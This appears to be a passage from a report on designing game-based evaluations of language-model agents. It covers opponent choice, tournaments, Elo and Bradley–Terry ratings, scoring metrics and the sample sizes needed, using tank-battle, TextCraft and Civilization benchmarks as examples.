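STAR gives similarly mixed results. Li and colleagues compared four text models with closely related models that accept images. Spatial mistakes made up a smaller share of the image models' errors in all four pairs, but the overall error rate rose in three of them, in one case from 19% to 60%. In that pair, multiplying the error rate by the spatial share suggests that spatial mistakes became about twice as common per command. The figures therefore support only part of the researchers' claim that the image models made fewer spatial errors and fewer command errors overall. The image models also acted less often, which the researchers attributed to the time it takes to process a picture. GLM-4.6 averaged 178 actions a game, while its image version averaged 72.

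The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle images better. Text is still the safer choice for testing strategy or teamwork, especially since even the last-placed model in TextCraft could read the text descriptions accurately. A tester who wants to study images should follow *TowerMind* and give the same model both formats, because two related models may differ in other ways besides their ability to process images.

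### Full or partial observation

A bad decision is easier to interpret when every agent knows where all the tanks and bases are, as in the tank game, because the agent had most of the information it needed. When agents can see only part of the game, testers have to work out what an agent could see at the time. An attack on an empty base may look foolish to a spectator but have been reasonable given what the agent knew, so testers need to log every prompt.

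In return, the tester can study scouting, memory and messages that report facts, all of which can matter long into a game. In the TextCraft turn with Haiku's nine soldiers, 49% of the map was still unexplored 100 turns into the game.

How a game hides information also matters. A player in TextCraft can pay for a scout, so ignorance is partly the player's own choice. In *TowerMind*, a cloud drifts across the map at random, hiding everything under it and stopping the player's units there from fighting. The player can burn a gap in it for a few seconds, but the cloud mostly adds bad luck. STAR gives only a rough estimate of an enemy unit's strength, and models have to request information with separate commands. A model may therefore play badly there because it planned badly or because it never asked where the enemy was.

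### Cost per game

Model calls account for most of the cost of these tests. A game of TextCraft cost between $0.23 and $6.93 per player, depending on the model, and the whole 900-game tournament cost $4,442. For $100, a tester could run about 14 games with Claude Fable 5.1 or more than 400 with GLM 5.3 Flash. Testers can often afford the fewest games with the strongest models.

The game software can add to the hardware a test needs. According to Wang and colleagues, tests built on StarCraft II need about 30 gigabytes of disk space and a dedicated graphics card, while *TowerMind* needs 0.15 gigabytes and an ordinary processor. TextCraft also runs without a graphics card.

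When the model writes a bot to play the game, testers pay for the model only during the hour it spends writing. In version 0.2 of StarSkirmish, each bot then played 234 games, so a model with five bots had 1,170 games. Those games measure the five bots precisely, but the bots are still only five attempts by the model. Testers with money left over would learn more about the model from a sixth bot than from another thousand games with the first five.

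### Matching the design to the question

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable design | What else can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find its way and follow the rules? | One model steering one unit, alone on the map | Unclear rules or a complicated answer format |
| Do agents work well together? | At least two separate models on a side, with the game handling movement | Hints about cooperation in the prompt |
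| Do agents share useful facts, or mislead others about them? | Separate models with partial observation and messages | How much each agent could see at the time |
| Can the model plan and adapt over a long game? | One model per side, taking turns, with the game handling movement | Illegal orders, and changes to the rules between versions |
| Can the model learn from practice and write a good player? | Program-writing, with several attempts per model and fixed opponents | The coding tool, the time limit and the reasoning setting |
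| Can the model act in time? | One model per side with a running clock | The speed of the servers |
| Can the model use a picture of the battlefield? | The same model with and without images, taking turns | Invalid commands |

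## Choosing teammates and opponents

A model's win rate depends on who else is playing. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models on 22 social games. In one of them, Werewolves, villagers try to vote out the players who are secretly werewolves. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games against other models, but only 63% when GPT-5-mini also played the werewolves. The villagers' model and the rules were the same in both cases, so most of the gap came from the change of opponent.

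In a tank game, the tester can fill the other seats with scripts, a fixed model, copies of the tested model or a mixture of models. The tester can also run a tournament among the models.

### Scripted players

Scripts cost almost nothing to run and their play doesn't change over time, so a tester can add a new model without replaying old games. Even a script that moves at random is useful, because it shows what a tank would score by luck.

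A model can learn to beat a scripted opponent without getting much better at beating anyone else. Artiles and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, handbooks like the one that had helped Haiku, each based on practice games against a single scripted bot. Against a bot that builds only marauders, Luna lost its first four practice games and won the next twenty. By then, its handbook recommended building only strikers. With that handbook, Luna won only 23 of 80 games against a panel of eight language models. After practising against a bot that builds only soldiers, it learned to rely on marauders instead, and won 63 of 80.

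A strong scripted opponent can also mislead testers. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess models by their games against a version of the chess engine Stockfish weakened with deliberate mistakes. One model was rated 1890, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021, but it beat both in direct matches, scoring 57.5% and 56.1%. The rivals' higher ratings reflected better play against this particular engine, not greater chess skill in general.

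### A fixed reference model

From Stage 4 on, *BattleAgentBench* uses Yi-1.5-9B, a small open model, as the reference model that plays the other agents. Every tested model meets the same opposition, so differences in score come from the tested models and from luck. Yi's weights are public, so anyone can run the same opponent years later, whereas a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

Yi barely plays better than chance. In the two stages where a single tank drives to a base, its average progress was 1.9 on the benchmark's distance scale, compared with 1.2 for a tank moving at random and 12.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Stage 4, Yi moved in the right direction on 46% of its readable turns, slightly less often than the random tank.

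An opponent like this seldom threatens anyone's base, so a model can score well in Stages 4 and 5 without being able to defend. The problem is worse in Stage 6, where Yi is also the only available ally. When Yi itself was tested in that stage, a fifth of its turns were unreadable. A model that proposes a sensible alliance to Yi may therefore gain nothing, and could easily score no higher than one that never looks for allies.

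A stronger reference model would help, but any single model can hide differences, wherever it ranks. Luna won 9 of 10 games against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the strikers-only handbook and all 10 with the marauder handbook. Against Claude Opus 5, it won 2 and 3 games. A tester who used only one of these opponents would have thought the two handbooks about equally good. The difference was clear only against a mid-ranked opponent, Claude Sonnet 5, which Luna beat 2 times with one handbook and 9 times with the other. Testers should therefore use several reference models of different strengths. For the tank game, they could keep Yi for comparison with the 2024 scores and add two or three models that can defend a base.

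### Copies of the tested model

In the tank game's team stages, the tested model's permanent teammate is always another copy of itself, which is common practice. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, which describes the game platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, includes two team games, and both test how well a model coordinates with itself. Using copies is convenient because the team's score can be attributed to one model. But copies may coordinate simply because they reason alike, which makes them unusual teammates.

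In August 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues tested for this effect with their one-shot games without messages. In one game, two agents each choose between A and B. If both choose A, one gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If each chooses at random with the Nash equilibrium probabilities, each can expect only 1.2 points. Two copies of a model that both default to A will do much better. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a model couldn't succeed just by always picking the first one listed.

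The score for each result compared the agents' joint payoff (*a*) with the lowest joint payoff at a symmetric Nash equilibrium (*N*), the best possible joint payoff (*O*) and the worst possible joint payoff (*W*).

- If *a* is at least *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*).
- If *a* is below *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*).

A score of 0 matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 is the worst. The equilibrium is the symmetric one with the lowest reward, so a score slightly above 0 is a modest achievement.

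The two strongest of the thirteen models did well in pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other eleven were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Most of them scored above 0 when both players gained from making the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to reach the same conclusion, and they have no basis for deciding which one should give way.

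The gains faded when the researchers put four to six agents into two teams. With two actions available, eight of the open models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six types of team game. With three actions, nearly every model fell below it in nearly every type. In pairs, by contrast, increasing the number of actions from two to ten had made little difference. The researchers suggest that an agent with one partner has only one other choice to predict, while an agent in a group has to guess how all the others will split among the actions. They left the two strongest models out of the team games to save money, so it's unclear whether those models would also have scored poorly in groups.

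Two tanks run by the same model may easily settle on the same target but have more trouble dividing attack and defence. They can use their different positions and exchange messages to decide which tank takes each role. Even so, a team may score well partly because its tanks reason similarly, and that advantage could disappear with a partner that runs a different model.

Teams of copies can also develop conventions that other players don't understand. Programs that learn a game by playing with themselves are an extreme case. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites results for such programs in a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, the programs averaged 172 points with the partner they had trained with, but only 36 with a partner from a separate run of the same training method. In another kitchen, the average fell from 145 to −81.

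Current language models seem much less prone to working well only with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues asked models to write programs that would work well with unfamiliar partners, although the models could test each program only with copies of itself. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 198 points with copies and 191 with programs from its other runs in the first kitchen, and 161 and 155 in the second. But Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120 in a third kitchen. Models in tank games also usually aren't told to prepare for unfamiliar partners, as these models were.

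### Mixed teams

The direct way to test whether a model can work with others is to give it a different model as a teammate. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of Grok 3 Mini on Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, so the two models apparently had no special trouble playing together. This evidence is preliminary and comes from only two models, in a game where all players share one goal.

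The results can be much worse when interests conflict. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting no matter what the other does. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When a larger model played a smaller one that usually defected, both ended up defecting. A tester who used only copies would have seen perfect cooperation, and might have expected the same in Stage 6 of the tank game, where rivals form temporary alliances.

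When a strong model and a weak one win together, the strong one may have done everything, so the team's score doesn't measure what each contributed. To measure one model's contribution, a tester can keep the partner and the opponents the same and change only that model. In Stage 5, for example, every tested model could play once with a copy of itself, once with a strong partner and once with a weak one. If a model did well with its copy but badly with both of the others, its score with the copy would be weak evidence of its teamwork in general.

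Mixed teams are also useful for comparing conditions rather than models. In the chat experiment by Artiles and colleagues, both teams had the same two models, so neither had the stronger players. The games covered three maps, both sides of each map and four player orders. Without this balancing, a good starting position could have looked like an effect of chat.

### A tournament

In a tournament, an agent's result doesn't depend on a single opponent. The TextCraft tournament is a good example to follow because Artiles and colleagues controlled most of what could favour one player.

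The researchers first chose settings for each of the 18 models. Versions of the same model at different reasoning levels played each other in a knockout. The winning version then played a match against itself in which only one side had a scratchpad for keeping private notes during a game. The highest reasoning level tested won for 14 of the 18 models. The scratchpad helped only three models, and across all 180 games the side using it won 61 and lost 114. Giving every model a scratchpad would probably have made most of them play worse.

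Each selection match had only ten games, and for three models the choice of reasoning level came down to a 5–5 tie, which the researchers resolved in favour of the lower level. The settings competed only against other settings of the same model, so the winning setting may not be the best against other opponents. The ranking compares models at their selected settings, not at equal budgets.

The tournament had ten rounds under the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records who haven't met before. Each pairing played ten games, one from each starting position on each of five maps. Each model played 100 games, and the whole tournament took 900. If every model had met every other, it would have taken 1,530.

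Astra won 96 of its games, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 82, Claude Opus 5 with 76 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 66. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 4.

Win counts are less reliable in the middle of the table because the models there faced different opponents. Claude Sonnet 5 won 51 games and GPT-5.6 Sol won 49, but Sonnet did not play Fable, Opus or Gemini 3.7 Flash. Sol played all three, and beat Sonnet 9–1 when they met. *Age of LLM* (2026), which describes another strategy tournament, also warns against comparing points per match between models that faced different opponents.

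Testers can also run fewer games between two models once it is clear which is better. The scheduler in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* does this when confidence in the better model exceeds 95%, and it cut the number of games by about 62%. When starting position matters, it can also replay the same randomly generated setup with the players' positions swapped.

### Turning wins into ratings

A rating adjusts a player's record for the strength of its opponents. The best-known system is Elo, which comes from chess. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write it, the predicted probability that player A beats player B is

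P(A beats B) = 10<sup>R<sub>A</sub>/400</sup> / (10<sup>R<sub>A</sub>/400</sup> + 10<sup>R<sub>B</sub>/400</sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. Suppose A has a rating of 200 and B has 0. Then 10<sup>200/400</sup> is about 3.16 and 10<sup>0</sup> is 1, so A's chance of winning is 3.16 / 4.16, or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives about 91%.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength γ and predicts that A beats B with probability γ<sub>A</sub> / (γ<sub>A</sub> + γ<sub>B</sub>). If the rating is defined as R = 400 log<sub>10</sub> γ, this is the same as Elo's formula. In practice, the two methods differ in how testers calculate the ratings. Traditional Elo adjusts them after every game. Under a common version of the rule, A, with its 76% chance of beating B, drops about 24 points if it loses and gains only about 8 if it wins. Testers who use Bradley–Terry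 usually calculate the ratings from all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. This suits language models, because a fixed version of a model doesn't improve during a tournament as a person might.

Artiles and colleagues calculated Bradley–Terry ratings, counting a draw as half a win. Sol's rating was 116 and Sonnet's was −51, so Sol ranked higher despite winning two fewer games. With a 167-point gap, Sol would be expected to win about 72% of games between the two. Each pairing played only ten games, so the ratings have considerable sampling error.

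Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. Artiles and colleagues centred their ratings on zero, while *Schedule, Rank, Profile* can set the weakest model to zero. He and colleagues added a player that moves at random and fixed its rating at 1000. A rating of 500 in one tournament therefore can't be compared with a rating of 500 in another.

### When one number hides the result

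A rating system assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weaker ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts that each player has a 50% chance of winning any match, although the winner is certain.

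The TextCraft results contain a similar circle:

| Pairing | Predicted from the ratings | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Luna wins 55% | Luna won 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek wins 53% | DeepSeek won 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna against Qwen3.8-27B | Luna wins 58% | Luna won 1 of 10 |

The 6–4 result could easily be luck, so this may not be a true circle. But the ratings were badly wrong about Luna and Qwen. A tester choosing between those two would learn more from their ten games than from their rankings.

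Circles also turn up when there are far more games. For *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens and ran a tournament among 50 of them. In 15% of the groups of three drawn from the top 20, the agents beat each other in a circle, compared with the 25% expected if every pairing were a coin toss. The agents trained with one method were the hardest to beat for outside opponents, which included two language models and a scripted bot. Yet these agents ranked 17.7th out of 20, on average, when they played the other trained agents.

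When results are circular, the ranking also depends on who enters. If ten more scissors players join the rock-paper-scissors tournament, rock will come first without having improved. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-identical players can distort Elo ratings. This could matter in a language-model tournament with several versions of the same model, if they share a weakness that one opponent exploits.

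Ratings can still be useful despite these problems. He and colleagues tested how well ratings predicted their models' results against stronger, similar and weaker opponents, and 21 of the 25 predictions were within two percentage points. Their ratings combined 18 games, though, so a bad match-up in one game could cancel out a good one in another. For a single game such as a tank battle, testers should publish the result of every pairing alongside the ratings.

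Astra's four losses show what such a table can reveal. In all four, Astra opened with almost only marauders, as it did in most of its wins. Strikers are an obvious counter because they do extra damage to marauders, and Fable won three times by using them. In one of those games, Fable saw a marauder on turn 37 and ordered its first striker on the next turn. It pulled its soldiers back from a fight they would probably have lost and had seven strikers by turn 58. Astra's last marauders were dead by turn 75. In another, Fable noticed that Astra had switched to soldiers and began training its own marauders.

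Strikers were the counter, but they didn't guarantee a win. Fable also built them in six of its seven losses to Astra. Gemini 3.7 Flash instead beat Astra once with marauders of its own, which fired together from high ground at one enemy at a time.

Astra won 7 of its 10 games against Fable and 89 of its 90 games against everyone else. Its overall win rate was as high as 96% largely because few opponents could use the counter successfully. If every opponent played like Fable, Astra would probably win closer to 70% of its games.

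## Scoring the outcome

Astra's 96% was a win rate, the simplest score for a competitive game. *BattleAgentBench* measures how far the tank gets in the first two stages and counts hits from Stage 3 on, instead of reporting win rates. In every stage, it also records how often the harness can read the model's answer and how often the tank heads the right way.

### Distance, accuracy and points

The main measure in Stages 1 and 2 is forward distance, which is how much closer to the base the tank finishes than it started:

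forward distance = L1(p<sub>start</sub> − p<sub>base</sub>) − L1(p<sub>end</sub> − p<sub>base</sub>)

Here *p* is a position, and L1 means the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap, which makes sense for a tank that can't move diagonally. Two other measures help to explain the result:

format accuracy = N<sub>readable</sub> / N<sub>total</sub>

move accuracy = N<sub>correct</sub> / N<sub>readable</sub>

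N<sub>total</sub> counts all turns, N<sub>readable</sub> counts the turns on which the harness found a legal command, and N<sub>correct</sub> counts the turns on which the tank moved in the right direction.

Suppose a tank starts 10 units to the left of the base and 6 above it, so it is 16 units away. After 60 turns it is 2 units to the left and 1 above, or 3 units away, so its forward distance is 16 − 3 = 13. If the harness could read 57 of the 60 answers, format accuracy is 57/60, or 0.95. If the tank went the right way on 51 of those 57 turns, move accuracy is 51/57, or about 0.89.

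*BattleAgentBench* doesn't define its unit of distance, but one unit is probably one tank width. A later version of the paper adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 79% of the way to the base. Its average forward distance was 12.8, so the base must have been about 16 units away, and the map is 16 tank widths across.

Move accuracy is easy to overrate without knowing how well a random player would score. The base usually lies in two of the four directions at once, such as right and down, so a tank moving at random goes the right way about half the time. Each wrong move also cancels a right one, so at 60% accuracy ten moves bring the tank only two steps closer, compared with more than nine at 97%. Five of the seven open models scored between 58% and 63% in Stage 1, only a little better than chance.

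The two accuracy measures can mislead when read separately. In Stage 4, the harness could read only 15% of Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral's move accuracy was 61%, well above the random tank's 49%, but this covers only the readable turns, so it moved in the right direction on about 9% of all its turns (15% × 61%). Move accuracy also assumes a known target. Stages 1 and 2 have only one, but in later stages an agent chooses among several, and the researchers don't specify which one counts. If it is the one the agent chose, a tank can have perfect move accuracy while chasing an enemy that doesn't matter.

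High format accuracy is not evidence of good play. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small language models on a new strategy game and restricted some of them to legal moves. Two of these restricted models each played 50 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and won 10% and 2%. They mostly did too little, averaging 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn compared with the random player's 2.8, and they ended turns with units at home and money unspent.

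From Stage 3 on, the researchers use a points score:

score = hits on tanks + 5 × hits on bases

A team scores 1 point for each hit on a tank, whether the tank belongs to another agent or is an NPC, and 5 points for each hit on a base. Since an agent's tank has 5 health points, shooting it until it is destroyed earns as much as hitting a base once.

### The results from 2024

The table gives the averages for the four API models, the two best open models and a tank that moves at random. The models are old, so their results are useful mainly for understanding the scale.

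| Model | Distance, Stages 1–2 | Points, Stages 3–4 | Points, Stages 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 4.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| InternLM2.5-7B (open) | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (open) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Random movement | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The published table for the two-agent level has the wrong column headings. It labels the results for Stages 3 and 4 as "Stage 4" and "Stage 5". Claude therefore appears to have two Stage 5 scores, 4.3 and 6.3. The correct one is 6.3, and 4.3 is its Stage 4 score.

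Scores are comparable between models in the same stage, but not between stages. Later stages have more enemy bases and tanks to hit, so the rise in Claude's average from 4.8 to 7.2 in the harder stages doesn't show that it played better there. The number of tanks contributing to a score also changes. Claude scored 6.3 in Stage 5 with two tanks and 7.0 in Stage 6 with one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo could drive to a base fairly well but hardly scored in Stages 3 and 4, so navigation was evidently not its only problem. Formatting was probably not the main problem, since the harness could parse 97% of its answers in Stage 3 and 88% in Stage 4.

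The more complicated answer formats can't fully explain why format accuracy fell after the first two stages. Gemma 2 9B gave readable answers on 10% of turns in Stage 4 and 83% in Stage 5, even though Stage 5 also requires a cooperation command. Testers who see a jump like this should read the failed answers before drawing conclusions about the model, because the template or the harness may be at fault.

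### What the points leave out

The prompts tell agents to destroy the enemy base while protecting their own, but agents earn points only for attacking. Ranking teams by points can therefore put a losing team ahead of one that defended its base. For example, a team that hits two tanks and hits the enemy base once, then loses its own base, scores 7 points but loses the game. A team that keeps a tank at home, drives off every attack on its base, and hits three tanks scores only 3.

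The same total can also come from very different play. Claude averaged 5.3 points over three games in Stage 3, or 16 points altogether. It could have scored these by hitting the enemy base three times and a tank once, or by hitting sixteen NPC tanks, of which there were ten in each game, and never the base. The published average doesn't distinguish between the first, which would be a reasonable attempt at the task, and the second, which would be a distraction from it.

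An average of 7.2 therefore doesn't tell us how often Claude won, or whether it won at all. Testers could fix this without changing the game, by reporting four things for each stage:

- how often the team won
- how often its own base survived
- its hits on bases
- its hits on tanks

The game server already has to track most of this to work out the points.

Even a survival rate needs a baseline. Against opponents as weak as Yi, a base may survive because nobody attacked it. A tester could play the same games with the team's tanks switched off and measure how often the base survives.

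### How many games are enough

Each API model played three games per stage, so one more hit on a base, worth five points, would have raised its average for the stage by 1.67 points. That is more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's average for Stages 5 to 7. Open models played five games per stage, so one more base hit would have raised their average by one point.

Converting the averages back into totals makes it easier to judge the ranking. In Stage 5, Claude averaged 6.3 points to GPT-4o mini's 5.7, which is 19 points to 17 over three games. With two more hits on NPC tanks, GPT-4o mini would have drawn level. Claude's first place is still fairly secure, because it led by 65 points to 37 over Stages 5 to 7 and was ahead in every stage from Stage 2 on. InternLM's place as best open model is less secure, because it scored 30 points in its fifteen games and Yi scored 25, a difference of one hit on a base.

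*BattleAgentBench* gives no measure of how much scores varied from game to game, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty properly. With win rates they can, because the number of games and the win rate are enough. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of games. For a model that wins half of 100 games, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 10 points either way. A score of 50 wins out of 100 is thus compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. To halve the margin, a tester needs four times as many games.

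This formula breaks down when a model wins almost all or almost none of its games. If it loses all 25, the standard error comes out as zero, as though another win were impossible. The Wilson interval handles such cases better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The confidence interval for the win rate runs from 0% to 13% for no wins in 25 games, and from about 90% to 98% for Astra's 96 wins in 100 games in the TextCraft tournament. For the chatting team that won 6 of 24 games, it runs from 12% to 45%. Since that whole interval is below 50%, the team's losing record is unlikely to be just bad luck, even with so few games.

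Testers most easily go wrong when they compare many models using only a few games each. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on six arcade-style games, with five levels per game and five attempts at each level. None of their 697 comparisons between two models on the same level was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, even where one model won all five attempts and the other lost all five. In a single comparison, a result that lopsided has a probability of about 0.8% if the models are equally good, but luck could produce five or six such results among 697 comparisons.

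The researchers could still detect large differences between models by combining the five levels of each game, which gave them 25 attempts per model. In the shooting game Aliens, Gemini 3 Flash won 80% of its attempts (interval 61% to 91%) and DeepSeek-R3.2 won 28% (interval 14% to 48%).

Small differences take far more. The number of games needed in each of two conditions is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

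To tell a 50% win rate from a 55% one, a tester needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 games per condition. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 games per condition.

A tester who wanted to know whether a new prompt raises a model's win rate from 50% to 55% would need more than 3,000 games in total. At TextCraft's prices, the tested model's side alone would cost about $700 with the cheapest model and more than $21,000 with the most expensive. Few testers will pay that, so testers should decide in advance how large an effect they care about and not report a 5-point difference from 100 games as an improvement.

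The number of runs needed also depends on the game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that 20 runs were enough to choose correctly between models 95% of the time in Cournot duopoly, in which two firms decide how much to produce. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their troops among several battlefields, needed 200 because the models differed so little in it. The paper used 300 runs for its main experiments. A small pilot with two or three models would give tank testers a similar idea of how noisy each stage is. *Legal Is Not Good* sensibly describes its 12-game results as only indicative and reports most of them separately.

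### Measuring progress during a game

Games are expensive to run, so testers want to learn more from each one than who won. This matters most when there are many players. If testers record only the winner of an eight-player game, they can't tell whether any of the other seven came close.

Forward distance is a simple measure of progress that works in Stages 1 and 2 because they have only one goal. Progress is harder to define in a battle. A score based on milestones, such as crossing the middle of the map, breaking through the wall around the enemy base and hitting the base, would have the same bias towards attack as the points score. A tank that stayed behind to defend would reach none of these milestones, however useful it was.

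Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, let finished games determine what counts as progress. They tested seven language models in Civilization V, a strategy game in which eight players each develop a civilization over hundreds of turns. Players can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. The model sets the strategy, and the game's own AI moves the units. The scoring works as follows:

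1. On every turn, the researchers log each player's position, using 23 measures that cover technology, the economy, the military, diplomacy and culture.
2. They train a statistical model on finished games to estimate, from a single turn, each player's chance of eventually winning.
3. They average each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compare the result with that of the strongest player.
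4. They adjust for the civilization each player had and combine all the games into Bradley–Terry ratings.

The researchers also tested how well the score that Civilization itself displays predicts the winner. They judged each predictor by how often it would rank a position that led to a win above one that didn't, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The displayed score reached 82.5%, and the best trained model, a neural network that considers all the players together, reached 86.5%. The overall gap is small, but the displayed score worked well only for wins by conquest. Players who won through science, culture or diplomacy often weren't leading on score, so a tester who relied on it would have underrated those strategies.

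The trained model had a weakness too, in that it made little use of information about wars, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the displayed score already reflects military strength, and because a single turn can't show whether a campaign is gaining or losing momentum. This would be a bigger problem in a tank battle, where the whole game is a military campaign. Testers could give the model the changes over the last few turns as well as the current positions.

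In 146 of the 551 games used for scoring, the winner did not have the best estimated standing over the whole game. The researchers corrected the standings in these games to keep the winner in first place, and found that leaving out the correction didn't affect the ten highest ratings. The winner may have come from behind in these games, in which case the progress measure adds information that the result leaves out. Or the winner may have been following a good plan that the model failed to recognise. For example, the model could rate a player as behind while their tank moves slowly towards an unguarded base, until the tank fires its first shot.

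The turn-by-turn estimates also show when players change their plans, which win rates alone would not. Most of the language models switched from pursuing one kind of victory to another between two and six times a game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the average for eight players. The game's built-in AI switched about 20 times.

None of the language models did significantly better overall than the built-in AI, which was rated 1500. The best, Kimi K2.5 with briefings from another model, reached 1503. A stripped-down player that chose technologies and policies at random reached 1339. The tests were in early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

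Progress scoring reduces the number of games needed, but a handful is still too few. Chen and colleagues added each player's games one at a time to see when its rating settled. Some ratings were stable after 20 to 30 games, while others kept moving until 50 or 60. Qwen 3.5, playing without briefings, had a rating of about 1550 after a few strong early games. Its rating fell to about 1450 after 20 games and ended near 1425. If the researchers had stopped after the first few games, they would have concluded that it was better than the built-in AI.

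The turns of one game are not independent. A tank team that gets a lucky start will look strong for the next 50 turns. Ten games of 80 turns produce 800 estimates, but for calculating the margin of error they are much closer to ten observations than to 800.

The method also needs finished games to learn from. The 551 games in the Civilization study included 194 in which the built-in AI played only against itself. Tank testers could likewise use games between scripted players, which take little compute to run, but should then check the estimates on games between language models. When Chen and colleagues trained and tested their models on separate groups of language-model and other games, the predictions became somewhat less accurate.

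### Separate abilities and their weights

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, kept the final result but added scores for five abilities: strategic planning, real-time decision-making, social reasoning, team collaboration and adaptive learning. They ran six language models on six games, including StarCraft II, Diplomacy and Werewolf, with ten matches per scenario. For each ability, they chose several measures, such as the share of collected resources that a StarCraft player spends. They rescaled each one using its lowest and highest possible values,

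rescaled value = (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and then combined them with weights.

Separate scores can show strengths that an overall score hides. GPT-4o had the best score for social reasoning, 83, but scored only 40 for real-time decisions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 41 for social reasoning and 66 for real-time decisions. Someone choosing a model to negotiate would want to know this, even though the models are now old.

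The overall ranking depends heavily on the weights. Gemini 1.5 Flash came first with 56.2, followed by GPT-4o with 54.1. A plain average of the five abilities would also put Gemini first, by 53.6 to 53.1, but leaving out real-time decision-making would put GPT-4o ahead by 56.2 to 54.9. Testers interested in strategy have good reason to leave it out, because one of its StarCraft measures is the number of answers a model produces per minute. As with STAR's running clock, a faster server could raise that number.

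Small gaps need the same caution here as in the tank results. Tang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V2.5's overall score of 53.8 as significantly lower than those of the leading closed models, but it was only 0.3 points below GPT-4o's, and both scores varied by more than a point between runs.

Tang and colleagues used expert insight into each game to choose the measures, so the scores partly reflect their view of good play. In StarCraft, the measures for strategic planning include how many resources a player collects and how much of the available technology it unlocks. A player who wins with an early attack would do badly on both. In TextCraft, the chatting team kept saving for expansion and lost, but a planning score that emphasised economic growth could have rated it above the team that beat it.

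A measure can also fail to test the ability it is named after. In StarCraft, Tang and colleagues calculate adaptive learning from the win rate and the share of commands that worked. A model that played equally well in its first and tenth matches could score highly without having learned anything.

Giving every measure the same weight is also a choice. In *GVGAI-LLM*, the overall score is an equal average of four measures: the win rate, the reward, the number of steps taken (fewer is better) and the share of steps that visibly changed something. The researchers justify the equal weights by arguing that each measure adds information, since no two they compared had a correlation above 0.7. The closest pair, the number of steps and the distance travelled, had a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderately redundant. But a measure can add information without having much to do with playing well.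 Steps that changed something, for example, had a correlation of only 0.21 with winning.

In the same study, agents reversed their last move slightly more often in the attempts they won (18% of steps) than in those they lost (15%), perhaps because they were exploring or correcting a bad plan. Taking points off for reversals because they look like confusion could therefore backfire. The figures combine six quite different games, so the pattern may not hold in each. Getting stuck was a much clearer sign of failure. The longest run of steps that achieved nothing averaged 137 in lost attempts and 14 in won ones. Testers should make this kind of comparison with their own games before they give a measure any weight.

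The safest approach is to choose one main measure before the games begin and match it to the agents' instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), a study of timed games of Risk, used wins as its main measure because the agents were told to win. It used territory, attacks and invalid moves as secondary measures to help explain the results. In Stage 5 of the tank game, the main measure would be the share of games in which a team destroyed the enemy's base and kept its own.

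## Measuring cooperation

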